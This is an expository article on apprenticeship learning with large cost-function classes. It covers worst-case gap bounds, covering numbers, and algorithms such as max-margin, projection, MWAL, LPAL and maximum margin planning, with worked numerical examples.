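# Apprenticeship learning with large cost-function classes

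## The problem: imitating an expert whose cost function is unknown

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recorded examples of an expert's behaviour. The aim is to do at least as well as the expert on the expert's own task, even though nobody has written down how to score it. The designer instead supplies a collection of candidate scoring rules, called the *cost class*, and the learner looks for behaviour that matches or beats the expert under every one of them. A small class is easier to handle but may omit the rule that actually applies. A larger class reduces that risk, and the set of all possible rules removes it, but learning may then require more examples, practice and computing.

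*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its motivating example. A driver trades off a safe following distance, clearance from the kerb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score, needs an exact weight for each of these, and choosing the weights is much harder than showing someone how to drive. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify such a score, and that in practice people adjust it by hand until the desired behaviour appears.

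### Policies, costs and demonstrations

The usual model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *cost function* $c$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the learner should keep the total low. (Many papers speak of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.)

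Some tasks stop after a fixed number of steps $H$, the *horizon*. For tasks that never stop, a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 keeps the total cost finite by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant cost of 1 per step adds up to 100, so the task behaves roughly like one with 100 steps. The *expected cost* $\eta^c(\pi)$ is the average total cost when an agent follows $\pi$, over the randomness in both the environment and the policy.

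*Demonstrations* are trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, recorded while the expert acts. The simplest way to use them is *behavioural cloning*, which is supervised learning with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It requires no cost function and no practice in the environment. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes its standard weakness. Training covers only the states that the expert reached, so a small error can carry the learner into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger errors and may never recover. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloning sometimes succeeds, so practice in the environment is not always necessary.

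*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a cost function from the expert's behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this problem is ill-posed because several different rewards can make the same policy optimal. For example, a cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Apprenticeship learning only requires the learner to perform well under the true cost, not to identify it. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

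One more object makes the comparison of policies tractable. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi), \qquad \eta^c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Some works, such as the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), normalise the occupancy measure to sum to one. The second formula writes expected cost, a complicated function of the policy, as a weighted sum of occupancies. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under any cost function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also use the fact that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over the actions in state $s$ recovers that policy.

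### The worst-case gap

Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathcal{C}$ for the cost class. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, put the goal of apprenticeship learning into a single number, here called the worst-case gap:

$$\delta_{\mathcal{C}}(\pi,\pi_E) = \sup_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\big[\eta^c(\pi)-\eta^c(\pi_E)\big] = \sup_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

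The supremum can be read as a maximum taken by an opponent who sees the learner's policy and then picks, from the class, the cost under which the learner does worst relative to the expert. The learner aims for a policy that does no worse than the expert under any cost in the class.

Why is that enough? Suppose the true cost $c^*$ is in the class. The supremum over the class is at least as large as the value at any single member, so

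$$\eta^{c^*}(\pi)-\eta^{c^*}(\pi_E) \le \delta_{\mathcal{C}}(\pi,\pi_E).$$

The left-hand side is the *imitation gap*, the learner's excess cost over the expert on the real task. If the worst-case gap over the class is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert. If it is 0.05, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most 0.05, whichever cost function in the class is the true one. Zhou and colleagues justify current methods in the same way, arguing that shrinking the gap over a class controls performance on every task in that class.

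The argument assumes *realisability*, meaning that $c^*$ is in $\mathcal{C}$. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails without this assumption. However, a weaker bound still holds if $\mathcal{C}$ contains a close approximation to $c^*$. If some member of the class differs from $c^*$ by at most $\xi$ at every state and action, the difference can raise the learner's cost by at most $\xi/(1-\gamma)$ and lower the expert's by at most the same amount, so the imitation gap is at most $\delta_{\mathcal{C}} + 2\xi/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng state a similar result for their class of linear costs.

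Many cost classes are symmetric: they contain $-c$ whenever they contain $c$. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat the gap over a symmetric class as a distance between policies. This gap is never negative, and it is zero only if the learner and the expert have the same expected cost under every cost function in the class. Driving the gap to zero therefore means matching the expert, and the method cannot certify that the learner has done better.

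A small example shows what goes wrong when the cost class is too small. Suppose each episode lasts one step in a single state, and the expert picks among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expert's occupancy measure is then this list of probabilities. Let $f$ be the function that equals 1 on the third action and 0 on the others, and let the cost class consist of all multiples $wf$ with $|w| \le 1$. A designer might choose this class believing that only the third action matters.

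A learner that plays the actions with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1 uses the third action exactly as often as the expert, so its gap on this class is $|0.1-0.1| = 0$ and it is a perfect imitator by the chosen criterion. Over all costs with values in $[-1,1]$, however, its gap is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. The worst cost puts $+1$ on the first action, which the learner overuses, and $-1$ on the second, which it never uses. If the true cost is 1 on the first action and 0 elsewhere, the learner's expected cost is 0.9 and the expert's is 0.6, so the learner does worse by 0.3 even though its gap on the small class is 0.

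### What makes a cost class large

Some classes of cost functions consist of weighted sums of *basis functions*, which are fixed functions of state and action that a designer chooses by hand. The natural measure of such a class's size is its number of basis functions, which is one for the class above. Neural networks have no such list of functions, and the set of all cost functions involves no design choices, so theorists need a measure of size that applies to every class.

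The usual measure of a class's size is its *covering number*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, define it as the smallest number of functions that can be chosen from the class so that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen one at every state-action pair. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten functions are enough for the class of multiples of $f$, those with $w = -0.9, -0.7, \dots, 0.9$. The class of all costs in $[-1,1]$ on three actions requires ten values per action, or 1,000 functions, and on a thousand state-action pairs the number is $10^{1000}$.

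The theorems use the logarithms of these numbers, which are about 2.3, 6.9 and 2,303 in the three cases. The logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of free parameters. A proof in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) uses the standard fact that a ball in $d$ dimensions has a covering number of the form $(1+\text{constant}/\varepsilon)^d$, whose logarithm is proportional to $d$. For a neural network with $D$ layers of width $d$ and suitably bounded weights, the corresponding term in Chen and colleagues' analysis is about $d^2D$ (roughly the number of weights) times another logarithm.

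The size of a class in this sense is different from its ability to tell any two behaviours apart. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studies that ability in generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic data by training against a classifier. It calls a class of functions *discriminative* if the gap the class measures between two distributions is zero only when the distributions are identical. It proves that a class is discriminative whenever weighted sums of its members, plus a constant, can approximate every bounded continuous function, so the members themselves can be quite simple.

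In the three-action case, one extra basis function is enough to give every wrong policy a nonzero gap. Let $g$ equal 1 on the first action and 0 elsewhere, and allow costs $w_1 g + w_2 f$ with both weights between $-1$ and 1. A learner with zero gap must then match the expert's probabilities on the first and third actions, and therefore on the second, since probabilities sum to one. The learner from before now has a gap of 0.3, half the 0.6 that the full class gives.

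That shortfall matters more in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues showed that even networks with a single neuron form a discriminative class, meaning that the gap is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But the gap over such a class can be tiny while the distributions differ a good deal. For inputs in a ten-dimensional ball, under their bound for a single rectified neuron, a gap of $x$ limits the difference in the average of any smooth, bounded test function only to the order of $x^{2/13}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.01 is compatible with a difference of about 0.5. Enlarging the class never shrinks the gap between the same two behaviours, so a small gap is a stronger guarantee when the class is larger. This is the practical case for big networks, since quite small classes are already discriminative.

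### What a larger class may use up

A larger class can use up computation, interaction with the environment, and demonstrations.

The learner has to compute the worst cost in the class and then improve its policy against it. For linear classes, a simple formula gives the worst cost, but for neural networks the learner has to search for it. Many older algorithms also solved a complete planning or reinforcement learning problem every time the cost estimate changed. Ho and colleagues stress that this *inner loop* can require an extremely large amount of computation in large domains.

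The learner needs no interaction in the three-action case, because it knows its own action probabilities. In a longer task, its occupancy measure also depends on transition probabilities, and if these are unknown, the learner has to discover them by acting. *Adversarial imitation learning*, a family of methods that train a policy against a learned cost, typically needs a lot of interaction, according to *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026). The size of the cost class can affect how much is needed through planning. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner's class of value functions (estimates of the long-run total from each state and action) contains the optimal one for every reward in the reward class. Adding rewards can therefore require a larger value class, and their bound on the number of trial episodes includes the logarithms of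 both classes' covering numbers.

In the three-action case, the large class becomes a disadvantage when the learner has to rely on demonstrations, because it sees only a sample of the expert's actions and never the expert's probabilities. Suppose that five demonstrations split 4, 1 and 0 among the three actions. This split has a probability of about 19 percent, and no other split is more likely. From this sample, the learner would estimate the expert's probabilities as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

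For the small class, the learner only needs to estimate how often the expert takes the third action, and the error is at most 0.1. For the class of all costs in $[-1,1]$, the errors on the three actions add up to $0.2+0.1+0.1 = 0.4$. A learner that reproduces the sample exactly appears to have a gap of zero under every possible cost, but its true worst-case gap is 0.4. It also never takes the third action, because the five demonstrations happened not to include it. Ho and Ermon describe the same failure in large environments, where a finite set of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unvisited and exact matching prevents the learner from ever visiting them.

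The logarithm of the covering number shows how fast this problem grows. For one fixed cost with values in $[-1,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average over $n$ independent one-step demonstrations misses the expert's true expected cost by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. For $N$ costs at once, the chance that any of them misses is at most $N$ times that. Holding this chance to 5 percent requires

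$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\log(40N).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the covering numbers above, the formula gives about 1,200 demonstrations for the multiples of $f$ and 2,100 for all costs on three actions. (Every cost in the class, not just those in the cover, is then accurate to within 0.3.) These are loose upper bounds, but they show that making the covering number a hundred times larger less than doubles the number of demonstrations required. For all costs on a thousand actions, the same formula gives about 461,000. Chen and colleagues proved a bound of the same general form for demonstrations of many steps, where the simple inequality does not apply because successive states depend on one another.

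On a continuous space of states or actions, the class of all bounded costs has an infinite covering number, so the argument gives no finite bound on the number of demonstrations needed. To work with such a broad class, a learner has to restrict it, for instance to networks with bounded weights, or add a *cost regulariser*, which penalises some cost functions more than others.

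## Linear cost classes and their guarantees, 2004–2008

Early work on inverse reinforcement learning tried to recover the expert's cost function. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In terms of costs, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, following it has a long-run cost no higher than taking any other action once and then following it. The long-run cost of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the individual costs, so this condition is a set of linear inequalities with zero on one side. The zero cost function satisfies all of them, as does any positive multiple of a solution or the sum of two solutions.

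Ng and Russell therefore needed an extra rule for choosing among the solutions. They preferred the rewards that most sharply separate the observed policy from others, and linear programming can find such rewards. This rule is a heuristic, but more data would not remove the need for it, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

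Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by matching the expert's behaviour. They assumed that the true cost is a weighted sum of $k$ known basis functions $c_1,\dots,c_k$ with values between 0 and 1, and looked for a policy whose expected total for each basis function equals the expert's. This works even if the expert is not optimal.

### Why matching is enough

Let $c_w = \sum_i w_i c_i$ be the cost with weights $w$, and collect a policy's expected costs under the basis functions into one vector:

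$$\mu(\pi) = \big(\eta^{c_1}(\pi),\dots,\eta^{c_k}(\pi)\big), \qquad \eta^{c_w}(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Abbeel and Ng call $\mu(\pi)$ the policy's *feature expectations*. The second equation holds because expected cost is linear in the cost function. The $k$ entries of $\mu(\pi)$ therefore determine the policy's expected cost under every cost function in the class.

Now let the class contain every $c_w$ whose weights have Euclidean norm at most 1. As Ho and colleagues show, the worst-case gap is then an ordinary distance:

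$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)=\sup_{\|w\|_2\le 1} w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\big)=\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot v$ is at most $\|w\|_2\|v\|_2$, so the gap cannot exceed the distance. The gap reaches this limit when $w$ is the difference vector divided by its length. This $w$ is therefore the worst cost, and the learner can find it by subtraction, without a search. In the three-action example with basis functions $g$ and $f$, the learner has feature expectations $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the expert has $(0.6, 0.1)$, so the gap is 0.3 and the worst cost is $g$.

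### The max-margin and projection algorithms

The remaining task is to find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng gave two algorithms for this, both of which solve a full planning problem in every iteration. The *max-margin* algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute $\mu(\pi_0)$.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, $t=\max_{\|w\|_2\le1}\min_j w\cdot(\mu(\pi_j)-\mu(\pi_E))$.
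3. Stop if $t\le\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the cost $c_w$, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the quadratic programme that a support vector machine solves to separate two sets of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from all the policies found so far, while the planner searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

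The margin $t$ is also the distance from $\mu(\pi_E)$ to the nearest weighted average of the feature expectations found so far. A learner can achieve any such average by drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of at most $k+1$ policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under every cost in the class. Alternatively, a designer can inspect the policies and choose one by hand, since at least one of them has a cost at most $\varepsilon$ above the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

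The *projection* algorithm replaces the quadratic programme with a formula. It keeps a point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu(\pi_0)$, and uses $\bar\mu-\mu(\pi_E)$ as the cost weights. It plans a policy to minimise that cost, then moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu(\pi_E)$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations.

The three-action example shows how max-margin and projection differ. Both start with the policy that always takes the second action, whose feature expectations are $(0,0)$. The expert's are $(0.6,0.1)$, a distance of 0.61 away. The first weights, $(-0.6,-0.1)$, give the first action the lowest cost, and always taking that action gives $(1,0)$. Projection moves $\bar\mu$ to $(0.6,0)$, which leaves a distance of 0.1. The next weights, $(0,-0.1)$, give the third action the lowest cost, and always taking it gives $(0,1)$. Max-margin can now match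 the expert exactly by mixing the policies for the first, second and third actions in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Projection searches only the line from $(0.6,0)$ to $(0,1)$, which leaves a distance of 0.051. One more iteration reduces that to 0.033.

Abbeel and Ng proved the same iteration bound for both algorithms. All feature expectations lie in a cube with sides of length $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the initial distance is at most $\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$. As long as the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, each iteration multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$. This factor is very close to 1 when $k$ is large, and the number of iterations needed is

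$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right).$$

In practice, the learner has to estimate $\mu(\pi_E)$ from $m$ demonstrations. For the final policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it suffices that

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one basis function per region and rewards in only a few of them. It came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions directly. Specifying which regions had rewards reduced $k$, and the method then needed even fewer demonstrations.

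Abbeel and Ng (2004) demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each in a simulator with 15 basis functions, then ran 30 iterations per style. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy. Lane use matched less closely, with 47 percent of the demonstration and 32 percent of the learned driving in the middle lane. The experiment had no true reward to score against, and a person picked each policy by inspection, so it is weak evidence of how tight the guarantee is.

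### A game over the basis functions

Matching has an obvious drawback when the expert is poor, since the learner becomes equally poor. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this limit by changing the set of weights. They required the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to one, so that every cost in the class is a weighted average of the basis functions. (These may now take values between $-1$ and 1.) A weighted average of excess costs is never larger than the largest of them, so the worst-case gap becomes

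$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)=\max_{i}\big[\eta^{c_i}(\pi)-\eta^{c_i}(\pi_E)\big].$$

This class is not symmetric, so the gap can be negative. Using it assumes that increasing a basis cost never improves a policy. A policy that has a lower value than the expert on every basis cost therefore outperforms the expert, whatever the weights are.

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights. The policy player can guarantee an advantage $v^*\ge0$ over the expert, because copying the expert guarantees zero. The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many to list, so they adapted a multiplicative-weights method that Freund and Schapire developed for very large games. They called the result *Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning*, or MWAL. Let $e_i(\pi)=(1-\gamma)(\eta^{c_i}(\pi)-\eta^{c_i}(\pi_E))$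 be the excess on basis function $i$, rescaled to lie between $-2$ and $2$.

1. Give every basis function the weight $1/k$.
2. Find the optimal policy $\pi_t$ for the current weighted cost.
3. Compute $e_i(\pi_t)$ for every basis function.
4. Multiply each weight $w_i$ by $\beta^{-e_i(\pi_t)/4}$, where $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $T$ policies, then return the mixture that plays each with probability $1/T$.

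Since $\beta$ is below 1, a basis cost gains weight when the current policy does worse on it than the expert, so it counts more in choosing the next policy. The weights change gradually; with $k=10$ and $T=9{,}300$, even the largest possible excess over the expert's cost raises a weight by only about 1 percent before rescaling.

The proof combines two facts. Each $\pi_t$ is optimal for the weights of its round, so its weighted excess is at most zero. The multiplicative rule also ensures that the weighted excess, averaged over all rounds, is at most about $\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ below the average excess on any single basis function. The mixture's excess on its worst basis function is therefore at most of that order. With exact planning and a true cost inside the class, the mixture's cost is at most the expert's cost minus $v^*$ plus $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

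$$T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},\qquad \varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

In a driving simulator with three features (collisions, leaving the road and speed), Syed and Schapire gave the projection algorithm and MWAL demonstrations from a bad expert who drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. The projection algorithm reproduced this behavior. MWAL drove at medium speed, with no collisions, and never left the road. It drove the same way when it had no expert, so in this case the improvement came from the signs of the features rather than the demonstrations.

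A designer who does not know the sign of a basis function can include both the function and its negative. Doing this for all $k$ functions and adding a constant zero function gives $2k+1$ functions, enough to cover all of Abbeel and Ng's rewards. The larger class is safer if an assumption about signs would be wrong, but it forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner goes back to matching the expert, with no guarantee of improving on it.

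### Ten basis functions and ten thousand

The approximate values below compare the bounds at an accuracy of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)=0.1$, a tenth of the largest total cost, and a failure probability of 5 percent. They use the explicit constants from the proofs and allow for error in the estimate of the expert.

| Bound | $k=10$ | $k=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations, max-margin and projection | 33,000 | 61 million |
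| Iterations, MWAL | 9,300 | 37,000 |
| Demonstrations, max-margin and projection | 12,000 | 26 million |
| Demonstrations, MWAL | 10,800 | 23,200 |

The improvement in the number of demonstrations needed probably comes from the analysis rather than the algorithm. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the error in the expected cost of $c_w$ cannot exceed the largest error on any single basis function, and controlling all $k$ errors at once adds only a factor of $\log k$. Abbeel and Ng also assumed that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most one, but their proof uses Euclidean distance, which can be $\sqrt{k}$ times the largest single error. Syed and Schapire, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, believe the smaller bound also applies to projection, but they attribute the reduction in iterations to MWAL itself.

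The benefit of the logarithm depends heavily on the limit on the weights. Suppose there is one basis function for each of 1,000 state-action pairs, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. Weighted sums of these can express any cost function, but a cost of 1 on half of the pairs needs weights that sum to 500. Dividing the cost by 500 brings it into the class, and an error of $\varepsilon$ on the original cost corresponds to $\varepsilon/500$ on the scaled one. Both MWAL bounds grow by a factor of 250,000. So with a very long list of basis functions, the bounds stay small only if the true cost puts little total weight on them.

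If the designer keeps the list of functions short instead, the true cost may not be a weighted sum of them. Syed and Schapire's guarantee for MWAL then weakens by $2\xi/(1-\gamma)$, as does the general bound for an approximate class. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of $\xi=0.01$ per step adds 2 to the bound, on a scale where total costs reach 100. More demonstrations or iterations do not reduce this term.

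The iteration counts also leave out how much computation each iteration takes. Each MWAL iteration solves a planning problem and then evaluates the new policy on all $k$ basis functions. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give the worst-case running time with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state. One sweep over the states takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations for planning and $k|S|^2$ for evaluation, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. On a 128-by-128 grid with four actions and 64 basis functions, one sweep takes up to about 1 billion operations for planning and 17 billion for evaluation.

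Evaluation therefore dominates the running time once there are more basis functions than actions. On a 48-by-48 grid, Syed and colleagues increased the number of basis functions, $k$, from 64 to 2,304, a factor of 36. With the faster of two standard planning methods, the time MWAL took to reach 95 percent of the expert's performance rose from 35 to 1,402 seconds, a factor of 40. The running time thus grew roughly linearly with $k$, although the iteration bound is logarithmic.

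All of these figures are for a learner that knows the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch an extension that estimates them from the demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations it requires grows with the cube of the number of states. For most problems, that would outweigh any dependence on $k$.

### One linear programme

Syed and colleagues removed the inner loop altogether. Their algorithm, *Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning* or LPAL, treats the occupancy measure as the unknown and solves for it directly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the candidate occupancy of each state-action pair, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $\hat\eta_i$ the expert's cost on basis function $i$, estimated from demonstrations. In terms of costs, the programme is

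$$\begin{aligned}\min_{x,B}\quad & B\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)-\hat\eta_i\le B\quad\text{for every } i,\\ & \sum_a x(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,\\ & x(s,a)\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes $B$ an upper bound on how much the learner's cost exceeds the expert's on every basis function, so minimising $B$ minimises the estimated worst-case gap. The second requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Syed and colleagues prove that every nonnegative $x$ satisfying this second constraint is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the learner can recover a policy from the solution.

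A single programme is enough because expected cost is linear in $x$, so there are no planning iterations to bound. The result is one ordinary policy instead of a mixture. If each $\hat\eta_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the policy's cost is at most the expert's cost minus $v^*$ plus $2\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes this accuracy, and the number of demonstrations needed to reach it is still logarithmic in $k$.

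The drawback is the size of the programme, which has a variable for every state-action pair. On a 128-by-128 grid with four actions, that is 65,536 variables. A typical solver has a worst-case running time of order $n^{3.5}$ for $n$ variables and constraints, so doubling the side of the grid could multiply the time by about 128. Real solvers do much better: going from a 128- to a 256-sided grid raised LPAL's time from 80 to 589 seconds, about a factor of 7. MWAL took at least 1,470 seconds on the larger grid. The number of basis functions hardly mattered to LPAL. On the 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 of them, it took 11 seconds against MWAL's 1,402. (Eight years later, Ho and colleagues timed LPAL at about ten minutes on a grid of 65,536 states, against four for their own method.)

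LPAL was faster, but MWAL sometimes found better policies. Syed and colleagues compared them in a driving simulator with experts who were each optimal for one basis reward and mediocre for the other two. When the true weights were random, the expert who only drove fast earned 8.25 on average, LPAL earned 8.84 and MWAL earned 9.83. The ordering was the same for the other two experts.

This can happen because no policy can beat such an expert on its best basis reward, so the best achievable worst-case improvement is zero. Every policy that is at least as good as the expert on every basis reward, including the expert's own, then solves the programme equally well, and LPAL's objective does not favour the better ones. MWAL's guarantee is no stronger, and Syed and colleagues could only suggest that the existing theory understates its performance.

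### Removing the dependence on the number of states

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, returned to the linear programme to make it usable when there are too many states to list. They allow each weight to be anything between $-1$ and 1. The worst cost then gives every basis function a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, according to whether the learner's cost on it is above or below the expert's, and the gap is the sum of the absolute differences:

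$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)=\sum_{i=1}^k\big|\eta^{c_i}(\pi)-\eta^{c_i}(\pi_E)\big|.$$

With one basis function per state-action pair, this class contains every cost with values in $[-1,1]$.

To shrink the problem, the method writes the unknown occupancy measure as a weighted sum of $d$ fixed vectors and optimises only the $d$ weights. Such a sum may break the conservation rule or go negative, so the method replaces the hard constraints with a penalty for violating them. Checking every constraint would still require visiting every state, so the algorithm samples one state and one state-action pair per step and uses them to form an unbiased estimate of the direction in which the penalised objective falls. After $T$ steps, it averages the weights and converts the result into a policy.

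The guarantee compares this policy with the best one the $d$ vectors can represent. Neither the number of steps nor the number of demonstrations depends explicitly on the number of states, though both can still be large. The required number of steps grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, because the penalty has to become steeper as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The final error also includes $\varepsilon$ times a term of order $k/(1-\gamma)^2$ or more, so $\varepsilon$ has to be far smaller than the accuracy the designer wants.

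The demonstration bound is quadratic in $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas MWAL's was logarithmic. The errors on the $k$ basis functions add up, so each has to be about $k$ times smaller, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes $k^2$ times as many demonstrations. The theorem has $k^2$ and the appendix has $k$, but the accuracy required in the proof supports $k^2$. Much of this increase reflects the larger costs in the class, which can be up to $k$ times the size of a single basis function.

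Kamoutsi and colleagues report no experiments. Their algorithm needs the transition probabilities, because each step uses the probability of reaching the sampled state from every state-action pair.

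## Nonlinear costs learned by repeated planning, 2006–2016

Linear cost classes require the designer to choose the basis functions, which takes a lot of work on a real robot. An outdoor vehicle's sensors report colour, slope, vegetation and laser returns for each patch of ground, but its route planner needs a single cost for each patch. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) estimated that tuning the conversion from sensor data to cost by hand takes an engineer several days per test site. Between 2006 and 2016, researchers instead learned the conversion from demonstrations, first with weighted sums and later with regression trees, Gaussian processes and neural networks.

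Most of these methods fit a single cost function and give it to a planner. The learner looks for a cost under which no policy does much better than the expert, whereas Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy that does well under every cost in the class. For a linear class, these problems are the two sides of one zero-sum game, but solving one side does not solve the other. In the three-action example, the expert sometimes takes each action, so it is optimal only if all three actions cost the same. A planner given that cost may return any policy, so the learner needs a further condition that ties the planner's output to the demonstrations.

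### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, used a margin for this purpose. The demonstrated path must be cheaper than every alternative, and the more an alternative differs from it, the larger the difference in cost must be. Each demonstration $i$ comes with its own map. Let $\rho_i$ be the demonstrated path's occupancy measure, and let $\ell_i(s,a)$ be a loss for visiting a state-action pair, for example 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 elsewhere. Writing $c\cdot\rho$ for $\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\rho(s,a)$, the learner minimises

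$$R(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[c_w\cdot\rho_i-\min_{\rho}\,(c_w-\ell_i)\cdot\rho\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The bracket measures how far the demonstrated path falls short of the required margin. A map has exponentially many paths, but only the one closest to violating the margin matters, and a planner finds it by minimising cost minus loss. The penalty on $w$ stops the learner from meeting the margin by scaling up every cost.

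With linear costs, this objective is convex, because a minimum of linear functions is concave and enters with a minus sign. It has kinks wherever the planner's best path changes, so Ratliff and colleagues used a *subgradient*, the slope of a plane that touches the function from below. If $\rho_i^*$ is the planner's path under $c_w-\ell_i$ and $f(s,a)$ is the vector of basis functions, one subgradient is

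$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_i(s,a)-\rho_i^*(s,a)\big)f(s,a)+\lambda w .$$

A step against $g$ lowers the weight of features that appear more often on the expert's paths than on the planner's, and raises the weight of those that appear less often. Each update requires solving one planning problem per map. Any fast planner works, including A\*, which searches for the lowest-cost path using an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost.

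With a constant step size $\alpha\le1/\lambda$, the weights approach the minimum geometrically until they are within about $\sqrt{\alpha C^2/\lambda}$ of it, where $C$ bounds the length of the subgradients. With steps that shrink like $1/t$, the weights converge to the minimum itself, but more slowly.

Ratliff and colleagues also proved a bound for a learner trained on $n$ maps in sequence. If some weight vector $w^*$ satisfies every margin constraint, the total loss grows at most in proportion to $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n\log n}$, regardless of the size of the maps. But this loss measures how much the learner's paths differ from the demonstrated ones. The method does not assume that the expert minimises any cost function, and it does not bound the imitation gap.

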